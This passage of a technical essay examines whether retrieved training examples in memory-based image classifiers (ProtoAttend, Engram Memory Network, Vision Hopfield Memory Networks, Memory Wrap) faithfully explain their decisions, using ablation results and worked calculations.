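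The neighbours' vote was about as accurate as the original network, scoring 99.1% against the network's 99.2% on handwritten digits, 90.9% against 90.6% on house numbers and 93.6% against 93.4% on traffic signs. Each neighbour counts for one vote, so nobody has to estimate its contribution. The winning score, which Papernot and McDaniel call credibility, also helps detect inputs for which the memory holds nothing relevant. When they gave the digit classifier pictures of letters, credibility averaged 6%, while the original network's softmax confidence averaged 33%.

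Three hundred votes are too many to show anyone, however, and the paper's best-known illustration leaves them out. It uses a photograph of Barack Obama throwing an American football, which a widely used image classifier had labelled "basketball". Papernot and McDaniel show the ten closest training images at the last hidden layer, but they chose these only from the predicted class, so all ten would have matched the label whatever it was. In these basketball pictures, seven of the players are black and three are white, many wear white, and the ball is often in the air near the top of the picture. Any of these features might have produced the match. When the researchers cropped out the ball, the prediction changed to "racket", which is better evidence that the ball mattered. It isn't conclusive, because cropping changes the rest of the frame too.

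Later versions drop the intermediate layers and use a stronger encoder. *Towards flexible perception with visual memory* (Geirhos, Jaini and colleagues, 2024) stores the 1.28 million training images of ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes, as vectors from DINOv2, an encoder that learned from images without labels. Copying the label of the closest stored image gives 81.1% accuracy, and a weighted vote among several close images gives 83.6%. A linear layer trained on the same encoder's vectors reaches 86.3%, almost three percentage points more than the vote.

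One voting rule gives each neighbour a weight of 1/(2 + its rank). These weights are the neighbours' exact contributions to the vote, but they depend only on rank, so the nearest neighbour gets the same weight whether it is a close match to the input or a poor one. Anyone who displays the weights should also show the similarities.

Geirhos and colleagues also used the contributions to improve the classifier. They classified each training image by a vote of the others and recorded how often each stored image had contributed to a wrong answer. Giving less weight to the images that did so most often raised accuracy from 83.6% to 84.1%. The gain is small, but using the contributions to improve accuracy is better evidence than a convincing picture. Their most accurate version, at 88.5%, gives the 50 nearest neighbours and their labels to the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash. This version is no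 longer a pure vote, because Gemini also receives the new picture and is right 69.6% of the time without any neighbours.

Recent networks still use voting. *DINO-KNN* (2026) labels each patch of an image by a vote among the most similar stored patches, each weighted by 1/(1 − cosine similarity). A neighbour with a cosine similarity of 0.9 thus counts twice as much as one with 0.8. *GraphNNK* (2026), which classifies graphs, keeps only neighbours that add a new direction in vector space, so its list should contain few near-duplicates.

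### What deleting a stored image does

When the stored values are labels, the earlier arithmetic for deleting a pattern gives the exact change in the prediction. Wang and Sabuncu (2022), in *A Flexible Nadaraya-Watson Head Can Offer Explainable and Calibrated Classification*, use this change to measure influence. They replace a network's last layer with a softmax-weighted average of stored labels, much as in matching networks. A stored image's influence is the amount by which deleting it raises the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct label. In the three-pattern memory, deleting the first cat lowered the vote for "cat" from 0.910 to 0.731, so if the picture is a cat, the first cat's influence is log(0.910/0.731) ≈ 0.22. The dog's influence is −0.09, because deleting it would lower the loss.

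They trained the encoder together with this averaging step and compared the results with those of an ordinary final layer, using two encoders and five image collections. With the whole training set in memory, the error rate ranged from 9.5 points lower than the ordinary network's to 0.7 points higher. The averaging version did better on birds, flowers and aircraft and slightly worse on dogs and on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes.

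The influence calculation assumes that removing one stored image leaves the match scores of the others unchanged. This doesn't hold for a vote among a fixed number of neighbours, where the next nearest image replaces a deleted one. More importantly, the calculation covers only deletion from the memory after training. It doesn't show how the network would have turned out if the image had never been in the training data, because the encoder learned from that image too.

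### Learned values can turn the memory into a code

Arık and Pfister (2019), in *ProtoAttend*, keep training examples in the memory but retrieve learned vectors instead of labels. The encoder computes a query, a key and a value for every example. Softmax or sparsemax turns the matches into retrieval weights *p*, and a linear layer *g* classifies a mixture of the input's own value *v* and the retrieved values:

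output(α) = g( (1 − α) v + α Σ pⱼ vⱼ )

At α = 0, the memory plays no part, and at α = 1, the input affects the output only through the weights. The training loss adds up the errors at α = 0, 0.5 and 1. According to the caption of the paper's diagram, the combination of retrieved values determines the decision at test time, which means α = 1.

On Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing in ten classes, the finished network scores 94.37% with the input's own value and 94.45% with the retrieved values, so we could not tell from accuracy alone which version was running. Arık and Pfister also trained the network with other losses, and the comparison is the paper's most instructive result.

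| Errors that training penalised | Accuracy, own value | Accuracy, retrieved values |
|---|---|---|
| Own value only | 94.28% | 13.13% |
| Retrieved values only | 10.92% | 94.21% |
| Both, and an equal mixture | 94.37% | 94.45% |

In the second row, every decision passes through the memory during training, and the network is accurate. Yet only about a tenth of the retrieval weight falls on examples with the predicted label, the same as if examples were chosen at random. The training objective did not require the network to retrieve shirts when given a shirt. The network could just as well learn to retrieve bags for shirts and boots for bags, as long as the linear layer learned to translate "bag" into "shirt", a possibility Arık and Pfister mention in a footnote. The memory would then work as a code, and a list of retrieved examples would correctly record what the linear layer read without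 giving a person a usable reason for the decision.

The mixed loss prevents this. Because the same linear layer must also classify each example from its own value, a bag's value has to mean "bag", and the best way for the network to output "shirt" is to retrieve shirts. With this loss, more than nine tenths of the weight falls on examples with the predicted label. So even when every decision passes through the memory, the retrieved examples are reasons for the decision only if their values have a fixed meaning. Labels have one from the start, but learned vectors get one only if training enforces it.

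The weights still aren't exact contributions, since two values with equal weights can change the output by different amounts. ProtoAttend normalises its value vectors, which should keep their lengths similar. Because *g* is a linear layer, the true contribution pⱼ g(vⱼ) is easy to compute, apart from any constant term in *g*. A display could show this contribution instead of the weight.

### The Engram Memory Network

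*Engram Memory Network* (Kim and Ha, 2026) describes the recent network most closely related to the Hopfield classifiers. (An engram is the physical trace that a memory leaves in the brain.) The network's memory holds 2,000 randomly chosen training images. For each image, it stores a 4,096-number visual vector from the encoder and a 512-number label vector shared by all images of the same class.

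The network reads this memory 24 times before it answers. It keeps a visual state *a*, a label state *b* and a set of retrieval weights *w*. Both states start at zero, and the weights start out equal. Let *h* be the encoder's vector for the new image, let the columns of A and B be the stored visual and label vectors, and let *r* = 0.05 be the update rate. Each step computes

a(t) = σ( r h + (1 − 2r) a(t−1) + r A w(t−1) )

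b(t) = σ( (1 − r) b(t−1) + r B w(t−1) )

w(t) = softmax( β₁ Aᵀ a(t) + β₂ Bᵀ b(t) )

The function σ leaves numbers between 0 and 1 unchanged and is almost flat outside that range. The visual state moves towards the midpoint between the encoder's vector and the retrieved blend of images, and the label state moves towards the retrieved blend of labels. The weights are then larger for stored images that resemble the visual state and whose labels agree with the label state.

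After the last step, the network gives each class a score, β₂ times the product of the class's label vector with b(24), and picks the class with the highest score. The encoder's vector *h* doesn't appear in the equation for *b*, so the new image can change the answer only by changing the weights. All the label information comes from the 2,000 stored images. A decoder also reconstructs the image from the visual state, but the label doesn't depend on the reconstruction. To explain the answer, the program displays the three images with the largest weights in w(24).

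### Weights computed after the answer

Those displayed weights come one step too late. The label state b(24) depends on w(0) to w(23), and the network computes w(24) only afterwards. As long as σ stays in its linear range, the second equation unrolls to

b(24) = 0.05 · [ B w(23) + 0.95 B w(22) + … + 0.95²³ B w(0) ]

The linear range is a fair assumption, because the label vectors have passed through σ and the label state is a shrunken average of them. The coefficients add up to 1 − 0.95²⁴ ≈ 0.708, so we can calculate each read's share of the memory's input to the answer.

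| Weights | Share of the label state |
|---|---|
| w(0), all equal | 2.2% |
| w(0) to w(11) | 35% |
| w(12) to w(23) | 65% |
| w(19) to w(23) | 32% |
| w(23) | 7.1% |
| w(24), shown to the user | 0% |

This is a reading of the equations, and no experiment has measured how much it matters. If the weights settle early, w(24) is close to the earlier weights, and the display is accurate enough. If different images received most of the weight in the last five reads, the display would show images that had supplied only a third of the answer. Kim and Ha list the lack of a convergence analysis as a limitation.

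The equations give some reason to doubt that everything has settled after 24 steps. Even if the weights never changed, the label state would have covered only 71% of the distance to its resting value, and it feeds back into the weights. The early reads also probably spread their weight more evenly across the stored images than the last one does, because the encoder's vector enters the visual state with a coefficient of 0.05 after the first step and 0.46 after the last, so its effect on the match scores grows about ninefold. The short list of images at the end may therefore omit many that helped produce the answer.

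A second consequence of the late weights is easier to miss. The term β₂Bᵀb(24) in the last softmax gives every stored image the score that the network has just computed for that image's class. Each displayed weight is thus proportional to

exp( visual match + predicted score of the image's own label )

If "cat" leads "dog" by five points, a cat photograph gets about 150 times the weight of a dog photograph that matches equally well. The predicted label therefore influences which images are displayed, so when all three carry that label, they are not independent support for the answer, though a viewer will probably take them that way. The same feedback helps the network reach its decision in the earlier steps, and only its last application comes after the decision.

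A program could fix both problems with little extra computation by storing the 24 sets of weights that entered the label state and averaging them using the coefficients above. In the linear range, that average gives each stored image's exact share of the label state, so a display based on it would show the actual computation.

### Resemblance and accuracy

Kim and Ha compare their network with four prototype networks, including ProtoViT and ProtoPNet, on five image collections. Their network has the highest average accuracy, 87.62% against 87.54% for ProtoViT. The lead comes entirely from photographs of skin lesions, where it scores 88.51% and ProtoViT scores 80.49%. On each of the other four collections, at least one of the prototype networks is more accurate, by between 0.2 and 5.4 points. The comparison may also understate how accurate the other networks can be, since ProtoViT scores 74.1%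 on the 200 bird species here, while Baniecki and Biecek got at least 84.5% with it.

The paper scores the explanations in three ways. Two programs that imitate human judgments of similarity, LPIPS and DISTS, compare each input with the images the network displays for it. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the top image has an LPIPS distance of 0.538 from the input, against 0.623 for the best rival, ProtoPFormer. Averaged over the image collections and both programs, the displayed images are 17% closer to the input than ProtoPFormer's. The third score estimates how much information the displayed image carries about the input, and the network beats ProtoViT on it by 42% on average.

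The third score, subclass alignment, measures how often the top image belongs to the same narrow class as the input. To compute it, Kim and Ha grouped the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 into 20 broad classes of five and trained the networks on the broad labels only.

| Network | Top image from the same narrow class |
|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 2.28% |
| ProtoViT | 15.93% |
| ProtoPFormer | 19.49% |
| Engram Memory Network | 39.87% |

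A network that picked an image at random from the correct broad class would score about 20%. The paper's chance level of 1% applies to picking at random from the whole memory. ProtoPFormer scores no higher than 20%, but the Engram Memory Network scores twice that, so its choice of image reflects detail that the training labels did not contain.

All of these scores compare the input with the displayed images without using the prediction, so an image-search program with no connection to the classifier might well score higher. The scores measure resemblance, which can help show whether an explanation is plausible but not whether it is faithful. In this network, the label depends on the total weight each class receives, whereas the scores depend on which images rank highest. Two cat photographs with equal weight contribute the same amount to "cat", even if one closely resembles the input and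 the other looks nothing like it.

Human ratings have the same limitation. In the journal version of *ProtoAttend*, Arık and Pfister (2020) asked seven people how much an extra picture helped explain the predicted class of an animal photograph. The network's top example scored 4.33 out of 5 and a random picture from the predicted class scored 3.97, so most of the score came from showing an animal from that class.

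A test of faithfulness would change the memory. One could relabel the displayed images without changing their visual vectors and see whether the answer changes to match the new labels, or delete the images from memory and measure how far the winning score falls. Kim and Ha report neither test, though the design would make both easy.

### What a short list costs

People can take in only a handful of examples, so both designs add a term to the training loss that shortens the list of retrieved examples. ProtoAttend's results show most clearly how much accuracy is lost by doing this. The table shows accuracy and the median number of stored examples that together hold 95% of the retrieval weight. For the short list, I used the sparsest version reported for each collection.

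| Data | Ordinary network | Softmax memory | Sparsest memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99.70% | 99.66%, 1,648 examples | 99.69%, 5 examples |
| Clothing | 94.74% | 94.42%, 2,702 examples | 94.47%, 2 examples |
| CIFAR-10 | 91.97% | 91.69%, 1,898 examples | 91.26%, 4 examples |
| Encyclopedia entries | 98.25% | 98.20%, 225 examples | 97.74%, 4 examples |
| Census incomes | 85.68% | 85.64%, 12,419 examples | 85.41%, 7 examples |

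Cutting the list from thousands of examples to a few lowers the score by less than half a point, and on two of the collections it doesn't lower it at all. The largest loss compared with the ordinary network is 0.7 points. However, a user shown only the top five of the 12,419 examples in the softmax column would know almost nothing about that readout.

Very short lists can have a different drawback. Arık and Pfister noticed that limiting the network to one or two examples sometimes made those examples worse, because the network matched on features that separate the classes but mean little to a person.

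The Engram Memory Network's loss penalises the gap between the average entropy of the displayed weights and log 3, which corresponds to an effective number of three images. Without this term, accuracy on CIFAR-10 rises from 96.69% to 97.37%, and the displayed images become slightly less similar to the input. The 0.68-point difference is probably real but not large, given that the paper's main results list 96.39% for what appears to be the same default network. The penalty also acts on w(24), the weights that are not used to compute the answer, so it directly encourages the network to display few images but only indirectly encourages it to use few in its computation.

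### What the encoder has already decided

Even a perfect record of the vote covers only what happens after the encoder has given the new image a position, and the encoder may have done much of the classification by then. When the memory holds a single image for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the largest DINOv2 encoder that Geirhos and colleagues tested still leads to the right label 59% of the time. The memory supplies the class names in that experiment, but the encoder must already have placed most images near others of the same class.

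The Engram Memory Network supports the same conclusion. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 96.63% with 200 stored images and 96.69% with 5,000, so which images are stored hardly affects its accuracy. Before adding the memory, Kim and Ha train the encoder for 30 epochs (passes through the training data) as part of an ordinary classifier on the same images and labels. The encoder has therefore learned to separate ships from cats before the network retrieves anything. The three ships on the display are part of how the network reaches the label "ship", but they cannot show why the encoder placed the new picture among ships.

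The retrieved images offered as reasons for a decision also depend on the encoder. When Geirhos and colleagues used photographs containing several objects, DINOv2 mostly retrieved images of one of the objects, while CLIP, an encoder trained on captioned pictures, often retrieved blends of several. Neither list of neighbours explains the difference. Deleting a stored image removes its vote, but if that image was also used to train the encoder, the encoder keeps whatever it learned from it. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge this limit when they discuss making a network forget data, and they recommend training the encoder on public images and keeping any data that may need to be deleted only in the memory.

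*SIC* (2025) tries to explain the encoder's part as well. It classifies a new image by its similarity to stored images and adds maps showing which regions of each contributed. In one example, the network only just recognises a cat, and the maps for the stored cats suggest that this is because it had learned to look for two eyes. A list of similar cats could not have shown this. However, a highlighted region may not be the one that mattered, and ProtoPNet's boxes often marked the wrong region.

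## Networks with a path around the memory

In a pure vote, the stored photographs alone determine the label. Most memory networks instead add what the memory returns to what the network has already computed and pass on the result. They often do this with a skip connection, which copies a layer's input past the layer and adds it to the layer's output, so the layer only has to compute a correction. Skip connections make deep networks much easier to train, and most modern image classifiers and language models have them. In a memory network, they also give the input a path around the memory. The network may reach its answer from the copied features alone, even when the memory retrieves photographs of ships for every picture of a ship.

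*Vision Hopfield Memory Networks for Image Recognition* is a good case to study because its June 2026 revision reports the effect of switching off the classifier's memory.

### Inside one block

For small images, the network turns each patch of 4 × 4 pixels into a vector and passes these vectors through its six blocks. Each block has a local memory bank of 2,500 slots and a global one of 1,000. Each bank divides its slots equally among the classes. Once a class has filled its slots during training, its new vectors replace its oldest ones. The banks stay fixed after training.

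A block starts by computing its queries. The local query for a patch is a linear projection of the 3 × 3 neighbourhood around it, and the global query comes from the average of all patches. Softmax retrieval then returns a readout *m* for each query *z*, and the block moves the query part of the way towards the readout:

z′ = z + β(m − z)

Wang and colleagues call this refinement. The block then joins *z* and *z*′ end to end, projects the result back to its former length, and adds the local and global results together. A small two-layer network processes the sum, and a skip connection adds the block's input *x*:

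output = x + F(z, z′)

Here F stands for everything between the queries and the skip connection. After the sixth block, the network takes a weighted average of the patch vectors, and a linear layer turns that average into a label.

Information about the image can bypass the memory in three ways in this design. The skip connection carries *x* around the whole block, and the joined vector contains *z* in its original form. The refined vector *z*′ is also mostly the old query, because β starts at 0.2 and training adjusts it from there. At that value, one step keeps 80% of *z* and mixes in 20% of the readout *m*. Two steps with the same readout would keep 64% of *z*, and three would keep 51%. Starting β at 1, which replaces the query with the readout completely, lowered accuracy on both image datasets the researchers tried.

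The features that bypass the memory are also useful. Each block applies the same linear projection to the neighbourhood of every patch, which is a convolution, as in ProtoPNet's encoder. Without the memory, each block would still combine neighbouring patches and add a summary of the whole picture.

### A close match changes the least

The refinement step adds β(m − z) to the query z, where m is the memory readout. If the readout equals the query, this term is zero and the block's output is the same as it would be without the memory. For vectors of length 1 and β = 0.2, the query moves by 0.09 when its cosine with the readout is 0.9, by 0.20 when the cosine is 0.5, and by 0.28 when it is 0. The memory therefore changes the query least when the match is closest, which is also when a retrieved photograph looks most convincing beside the input.

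The memory also adds little if it returns nearly the same vector for every picture. This happens when the softmax is flat, because every readout is then close to the average of the bank and pulls each query towards the same point. Later layers can easily learn to compensate for a constant pull.

These possibilities follow from the equation, but they don't show how much a trained network uses its memory. Even a small movement can change a borderline picture's class, and many small movements can add up over six blocks.

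### Training without retrieval

One way to find out is to train the network without retrieval, which Wang and colleagues did by setting the number of refinement steps to zero. The branches still computed their projections, but nothing read the banks. The table gives the accuracy on three collections of small images, averaged over three training runs. It also gives the average accuracy on CIFAR-10 images that the researchers damaged with noise, black squares or changes in contrast.

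| Refinement steps | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Fashion-MNIST | Damaged CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.56% | 75.84% | 92.05% | 71.65% |
| 1 | 93.94% | 76.58% | 92.27% | 73.79% |
| 2 | 94.28% | 76.59% | 92.48% | 74.35% |

One step gains 0.38 points on CIFAR-10, or about 38 of the 10,000 test pictures. That is more than three times the standard deviation between training runs, so the gain is probably real. The step helps more on damaged pictures, where it adds 2.1 points. But a network without retrieval already gets nearly 94% of ordinary pictures right, and the paper itself says that the memories are "not required for basic recognition". (An appendix to an earlier version said, of the same comparison, that removing refinement "substantially hurts performance".)

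The revision shows that the program did not write any examples into the memory under the main training recipe. That recipe includes MixUp and CutMix, which blend two training images and their labels. The memory stores each vector under a single class, so it has no obvious place for a blend, which is probably why no examples were written to it.

An unfilled bank still returns a readout, since softmax weights add up to 1 whatever the slots contain. Refinement would shrink the query to (1 − β)z if the slots held zeros, or add a mixture of random vectors if they held random starting values. Either way, the readout would not come from training photographs. The 0.38 points therefore can't measure the value of stored examples, and nobody could explain a decision of the network that scored 93.94% by pointing to photographs it retrieved.

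The same problem affects the paper's account of why the network learns well from little data. With a tenth of the CIFAR-10 labels, the network reaches 80.22% accuracy, against 76.14% for the best of six other designs. The paper attributes this to stored prototypes, which the network can reuse for new pictures. But it also states that all results come from the main recipe unless it says otherwise, and under that recipe the banks held no examples to reuse. The advantage may come from the convolution-like neighbourhoods instead. Empty banks would also explain why accuracy on CIFAR-10 stayed between 93.93% and 94.14% as the local bank grew from 1,500 to 4,500 slots, though a filled memory that hardly mattered would give the same result.

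### Switching off a filled memory

The revision also describes networks whose memory did contain examples. The researchers trained one with strong augmentation (heavy random changes to the training images) and made sure its memory was filled. They trained another with clean labels, so each training image kept its one true class. Then they switched off both the local and global reads in the trained networks.

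| Training | Accuracy lost | Predictions changed |
|---|---|---|
| Strong augmentation | 1.23 points | 3.98% |
| Clean labels | 66.17 points | 75.27% |

In the first network, about 96% of the predictions stayed the same. Accuracy fell by 1.23 points, so the pictures that went from right to wrong outnumbered those that went from wrong to right by 1.23% of the test set. Together these two groups cannot exceed 3.98% of the test set. Correct answers therefore depended on the memory for between 1.2% and 2.6% of all pictures, and up to 1.4% went from wrong to right. For the pictures whose predictions stayed the same, a display of retrieved ships would show something the network had read but did not need for its prediction.

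By the same calculation, the second network lost the correct answer on 66% to 71% of all pictures. It had come to depend almost completely on its reads, even though it had the same skip connections and the same copy of the original query beside the refined one.

The two networks share an architecture, so the training data and labels determined whether the memory mattered. A statement such as "V-HMNs are interpretable because they retrieve prototypes" can therefore be true of one trained network and false of another, and each one needs to be tested separately. A network might also need retesting after further training.

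It is less clear why the two recipes had such different effects. One guess is that heavy augmentation makes the current picture a poor match for anything in the bank, so gradient descent gets better results by strengthening the features that bypass the bank. With clean images, the queries would resemble the stored vectors much more, so the later layers could rely on the refined version.

Rao, Wa and Athavale (2026), in *Graph Hopfield Networks*, found that the memory's contribution also depended on circumstances in a different kind of network, which classifies the nodes of a graph, such as papers linked by citations, by combining retrieval from a memory with smoothing between neighbouring nodes. The memory added up to 2.0 points of accuracy on sparse citation networks, and up to 5 points of robustness when the researchers hid some of the nodes' features. But on graphs of products that Amazon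 customers buy together, even the version with its memory disabled beat every standard method in the comparison, so a memory network can outperform other methods for reasons unrelated to its memory.

### Removing the path instead

The memory may have supported a prediction even if switching off the memory leaves that prediction unchanged. When the direct path and the memory both favour "ship", either may be enough alone, as with the two cat photographs in the three-pattern network. Testing whether the memory alone could have produced the decision requires removing the direct path.

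La Rosa, Capobianco and Nardi (2021), in *Memory Wrap*, trained networks with and without a path around the memory. Their design replaces the last layer of an ordinary image classifier. It compares the new picture with 100 random training images, weights them by sparsemax, and joins the readout to the new picture's encoding. A small network with one hidden layer then classifies the joined vector. In the Only Memory variant, this network receives only the readout. The table shows accuracy with one of their encoders, MobileNet-v2, averaged over 15 runs.

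| Training data | Ordinary classifier | Only Memory | Memory and direct path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 house numbers | 42.71% | 60.60% | 66.93% |
| 5,000 house numbers | 85.52% | 88.77% | 88.68% |
| 1,000 CIFAR-10 images | 38.57% | 43.15% | 43.87% |
| 5,000 CIFAR-10 images | 72.77% | 75.56% | 75.33% |

With 5,000 images, the direct path doesn't improve accuracy, so a designer could leave it out and have every decision pass through the memory. With 1,000 house numbers, it adds six points of accuracy. La Rosa and colleagues suspect that the encoding of the input lets the network use additional shortcuts. Their comparison shows that a memory can support accurate decisions by itself, but it doesn't show how much the network with both paths relies on each, because that network learned its own weights.

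La Rosa and colleagues tried to settle whether the memory influences the decision with a measure they call explanation accuracy. They feed the stored image with the largest retrieval weight to the network as a new input, with a fresh memory set, and check whether the network predicts the same class as before. After training on 5,000 house numbers, networks with the direct path around the memory predicted the same class in 94.56% of cases, and networks without it did so in 93.79%. La Rosa and colleagues conclude from the small difference that the memory heavily influences the decision.

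A high score on this measure cannot show whether the memory affected the network's decision, because the measure compares two predictions without changing what the network reads from memory to make the first. The stored image got the largest weight because its encoding resembles that of the input, and almost any classifier gives similar encodings the same label. A network that ignored its memory completely could therefore score just as high.

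### Why a corrupted memory does more harm than none

Instead of removing the memory, one can damage it. In the V-HMN trained with strong augmentation, shuffling the memory cost 14.69 points, about twelve times as much as switching it off. (The readout is a sum over slots, so their order makes no difference. A shuffle can only do harm by mixing up what the slots contain or what a given match returns.)

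Most of the nearly 15-point loss must come from the wrong content that the shuffled memory supplies, because the network without any memory also lacks the correct information and loses only 1.23 points. The size of the loss is therefore not, by itself, strong evidence that the network relies on its memory.

For example, suppose the direct path gives "ship" a lead of 3 points over "truck", and the intact memory adds another 0.5. Switching the memory off reduces the lead from 3.5 to 3, and the network still answers "ship". But a corrupted memory that favours "truck" by 4 points puts "truck" ahead by 1, and the answer changes. Corrupting the memory can therefore change the answer even though the correct content barely affected the original decision.

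The refinement equation makes such an asymmetry likely. Correct retrieval returns something close to the query, so *m* − *z* is small. Corrupt content can lie in any direction, and the step then moves the query further than it ever did in training.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish the two effects in general terms. Replacing the value of a component, such as an attention head, can make the network do worse by removing information about the input, which they call deletion. It can also do so by supplying false information, which they call spoofing. Spoofing may make the network treat a picture like a different one, or may create a combination of signals that never occurred in training and that the later layers can't process sensibly.

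One way to reduce spoofing is to search for the constant replacement that does the least damage. Any constant deletes all the component's information about the input, so if another constant does more damage, the excess comes from spoofing. This method was tested on GPT-2-small, an early language model, with sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to". For the median component, the best constant did only 11.1% as much damage as zero, 33.0% as much as the component's average value, and 17.7% as much as its value on another random sentence. Most of the damage measured by the usual methods therefore came from spoofing.

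This also affects how we should read the 66.17 points that the clean-label V-HMN lost. Skipping the refinement step gives the later layers two identical copies of the query instead of the query and a corrected version. They never saw such a pair in training, which may account for some of the loss. The clean-label network fails without its reads, but that doesn't show whether it depends on *which* patterns the memory returns for a given picture. One could test this by giving every picture the same readout, chosen, as Li and Janson suggest, to do the least harm. If accuracy stayed low, the network would need the particular patterns it retrieves. If most of the accuracy returned, the network would mainly need its usual kind of correction, and the ships on the display would explain little.

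The problem is common to most tests that change a network's internal values. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) examines a wide range of these tests and finds that they often push a network into internal states that it does not produce on natural inputs. This can be harmless or seriously misleading, depending on how the rest of the network responds to such states. So neither removal nor corruption cleanly measures reliance. A small effect of removal is easier to interpret, though, because an unnatural state usually adds damage. The 1.23 points are good evidence that the first network hardly needed its memory, while the 14.69 points are mainly evidence that its later layers responded to the memory's output.

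### Whether the top slot comes from the right class

A display usually shows the slot with the largest retrieval weight. In the last block of the network, Wang and colleagues counted how often that slot came from the same class as the test picture, and how often at least one of the top five slots did.

| Data | Local, top slot | Global, top slot | Chance | Local, any of five | Global, any of five | Chance |
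|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 30.87% | 36.32% | 10% | 61.38% | 81.43% | 41% |
| CIFAR-100 | 1.92% | 7.82% | 1% | 6.73% | 24.19% | 4.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 35.73% | 68.80% | 10% | 73.44% | 96.24% | 41% |

The chance levels for five slots differ from the paper's. Its 50% for ten classes comes from multiplying the 10% for one slot by five, a method that would give 100% for ten slots. The probability that all five slots miss is 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59, so the correct figure is about 41%. The mistake understates the paper's own result, because the local memory's 61.38% is further above chance than it appeared.

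Every rate is above chance, so the similarity measure carries information about the class. The researchers also averaged the retrieval weights over all pictures of the first class. On CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, the weights were highest on the slots that belong to that class. On CIFAR-100, where each class has 1% of the slots, they saw no such pattern.

The top slots are poor explanations of the network's decisions, though. On CIFAR-10, the most heavily weighted local slot comes from the wrong class more than two thirds of the time. On CIFAR-100, the top global slot comes from the wrong class for 92% of the pictures. A network with the 76.58% accuracy reported in the main results would therefore have to classify at least 69% of all CIFAR-100 pictures correctly despite a top global slot from the wrong class. This gives reason to doubt that the retrieved slot explains those answers.

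One can partly defend the local memory. It matches small neighbourhoods, so a patch from the wrong class may still be a good match for a piece of sky or a wheel. Blue sky, for example, looks much the same above a ship as behind an aeroplane. Such a match isn't evidence for one class over another, at least not in a way a viewer could recognise. A broad softmax may also give the right class a majority of the weight even when the single largest weight falls on a patch from another class.

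### Retrieval under slight noise

If a retrieved photograph is the reason for a decision, it should remain the reason when the picture changes imperceptibly. The researchers recorded the top five memory slots for each clean CIFAR-10 test picture, then added random noise. With noise of standard deviation 0.05 (about 13 on a scale of 0 to 255, if pixel values run from 0 to 1), the new top slot was among the original five only about 20% of the time. Covering a 16 × 16 square, a quarter of the picture, lowered the figure to below 20%.

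The vectors in the slots changed much less. The cosine similarity between the old top slot and the new one averaged about 0.9 at a noise level of 0.07 and about 0.7 at 0.30, the strongest noise tested. It stayed above 0.9 even when a 20 × 20 square covered 39% of the picture. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign of robustness, because the network switches between neighbouring slots with nearly the same meaning.

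That view is reasonable for the network's computation, because if two slots hold nearly the same vector, it hardly matters which gets the larger weight. But the similarities need a baseline, which is the average cosine between random pairs of slots. If all the vectors in the bank share a large component, two unrelated slots might also score 0.8 or 0.9, and the new slot's resemblance to the old one would mean little.

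The switching is a problem for the viewer either way. Two copies of a photograph that look identical would be shown with different retrieved photographs, and the viewer might reasonably explain the network's decision differently for each. Hoffmann and colleagues needed carefully chosen noise to move ProtoPNet's matches to absurd places, but here random noise was enough to change the list. A display could partly correct for this by repeating the retrieval under slight noise and showing only the photographs that keep coming back, or by presenting a cluster of similar slots as one item. It would then more accurately show what the memory contributes, which is a region of the vector space rather than a particular ship.

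### What the researchers claim for the retrieved patterns

The paper's wording has become more cautious. The abstract of the March 2026 version said that retrieval makes decisions "more interpretable", while the revised abstract refers to "a prototype-based form of interpretability". The revision also describes the retrieved patterns as "inspectable retrieval traces", not complete rationales for the network's decisions. This description fairly reflects what the tests support, but the main text still makes the stronger claim that the activations expose the patterns supporting each decision.

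Their case for the usefulness of these traces rests mostly on examples. For a test picture, the program picks the patch with the largest weight in the final average and shows the closest slots in the local and global banks. The local memory returned similar parts of other cars and ships for pictures of cars and ships, often in similar positions. The global memory returned the same animals in other poses for pictures of dogs and deer. A developer can use such examples to see what the banks contain and what the encoder treats as alike, whereas an ordinary classifier has no bank to inspect. But the illustrations use patches of 8 × 8 pixels instead of the 4 × 4 in the main experiments. They also look much tidier than one would expect from a local memory whose top slot matches the class 31% of the time.

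Retrieved items can also help identify unreliable predictions, even if they don't explain them. In Memory Wrap, the network was much less accurate when it assigned the most heavily weighted stored image to a different class from the input. After training on 5,000 images, accuracy in these cases was 45.80% on CIFAR-10 and 49.02% on house numbers, against 75.33% and 88.68% overall. A program could send a picture to a person for checking when the two classes differ, whether or not the stored image affected the label.

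A caption for the V-HMN's display could be equally modest. For the network trained with strong augmentation, the caption might read that the memory returned these ships, and that switching off the memory leaves the label unchanged for about 96 pictures in 100. The program could also run the network again without its memory reads and report whether the label changes for this particular picture.

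## How many retrieved patterns it takes to guarantee a decision

ProtoPNet's label depends only on how strongly each stored prototype matches the photograph. A display of the best matches can still mislead, even when every match is accurate, because the omitted prototypes could together change the label. Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2025) worked out how many prototypes the list must include to rule this out in *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks*.

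### One explanation for two penguins

The first example is an invented ProtoPNet that distinguishes emperor penguins from royal penguins using five prototypes. The table shows how much each prototype counts for each species and how strongly it matches each of two pictures.

| Prototype | Weight for emperor | Weight for royal | Score, picture A | Score, picture B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor beak | 10 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
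| Emperor yellow neck patch | 10 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Black back, white belly | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Royal beak | 0 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Royal yellow crests | 0 | 15 | 2 | 2 |

For picture A, "emperor" gets 10 + 30 + 7 = 47 points and "royal" gets 5 + 80 + 30 = 115, so the network outputs "royal penguin". For picture B, "royal" again gets 115, but "emperor" gets 60 + 70 + 7 = 137, so the network outputs "emperor penguin".

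A display that shows only the strongest match gives the same explanation for both pictures, a royal beak with a score of 8. This explanation is true of both pictures. It can't be the whole reason for picture A's label, though it looks like a good one, because the network gave picture B the opposite label.

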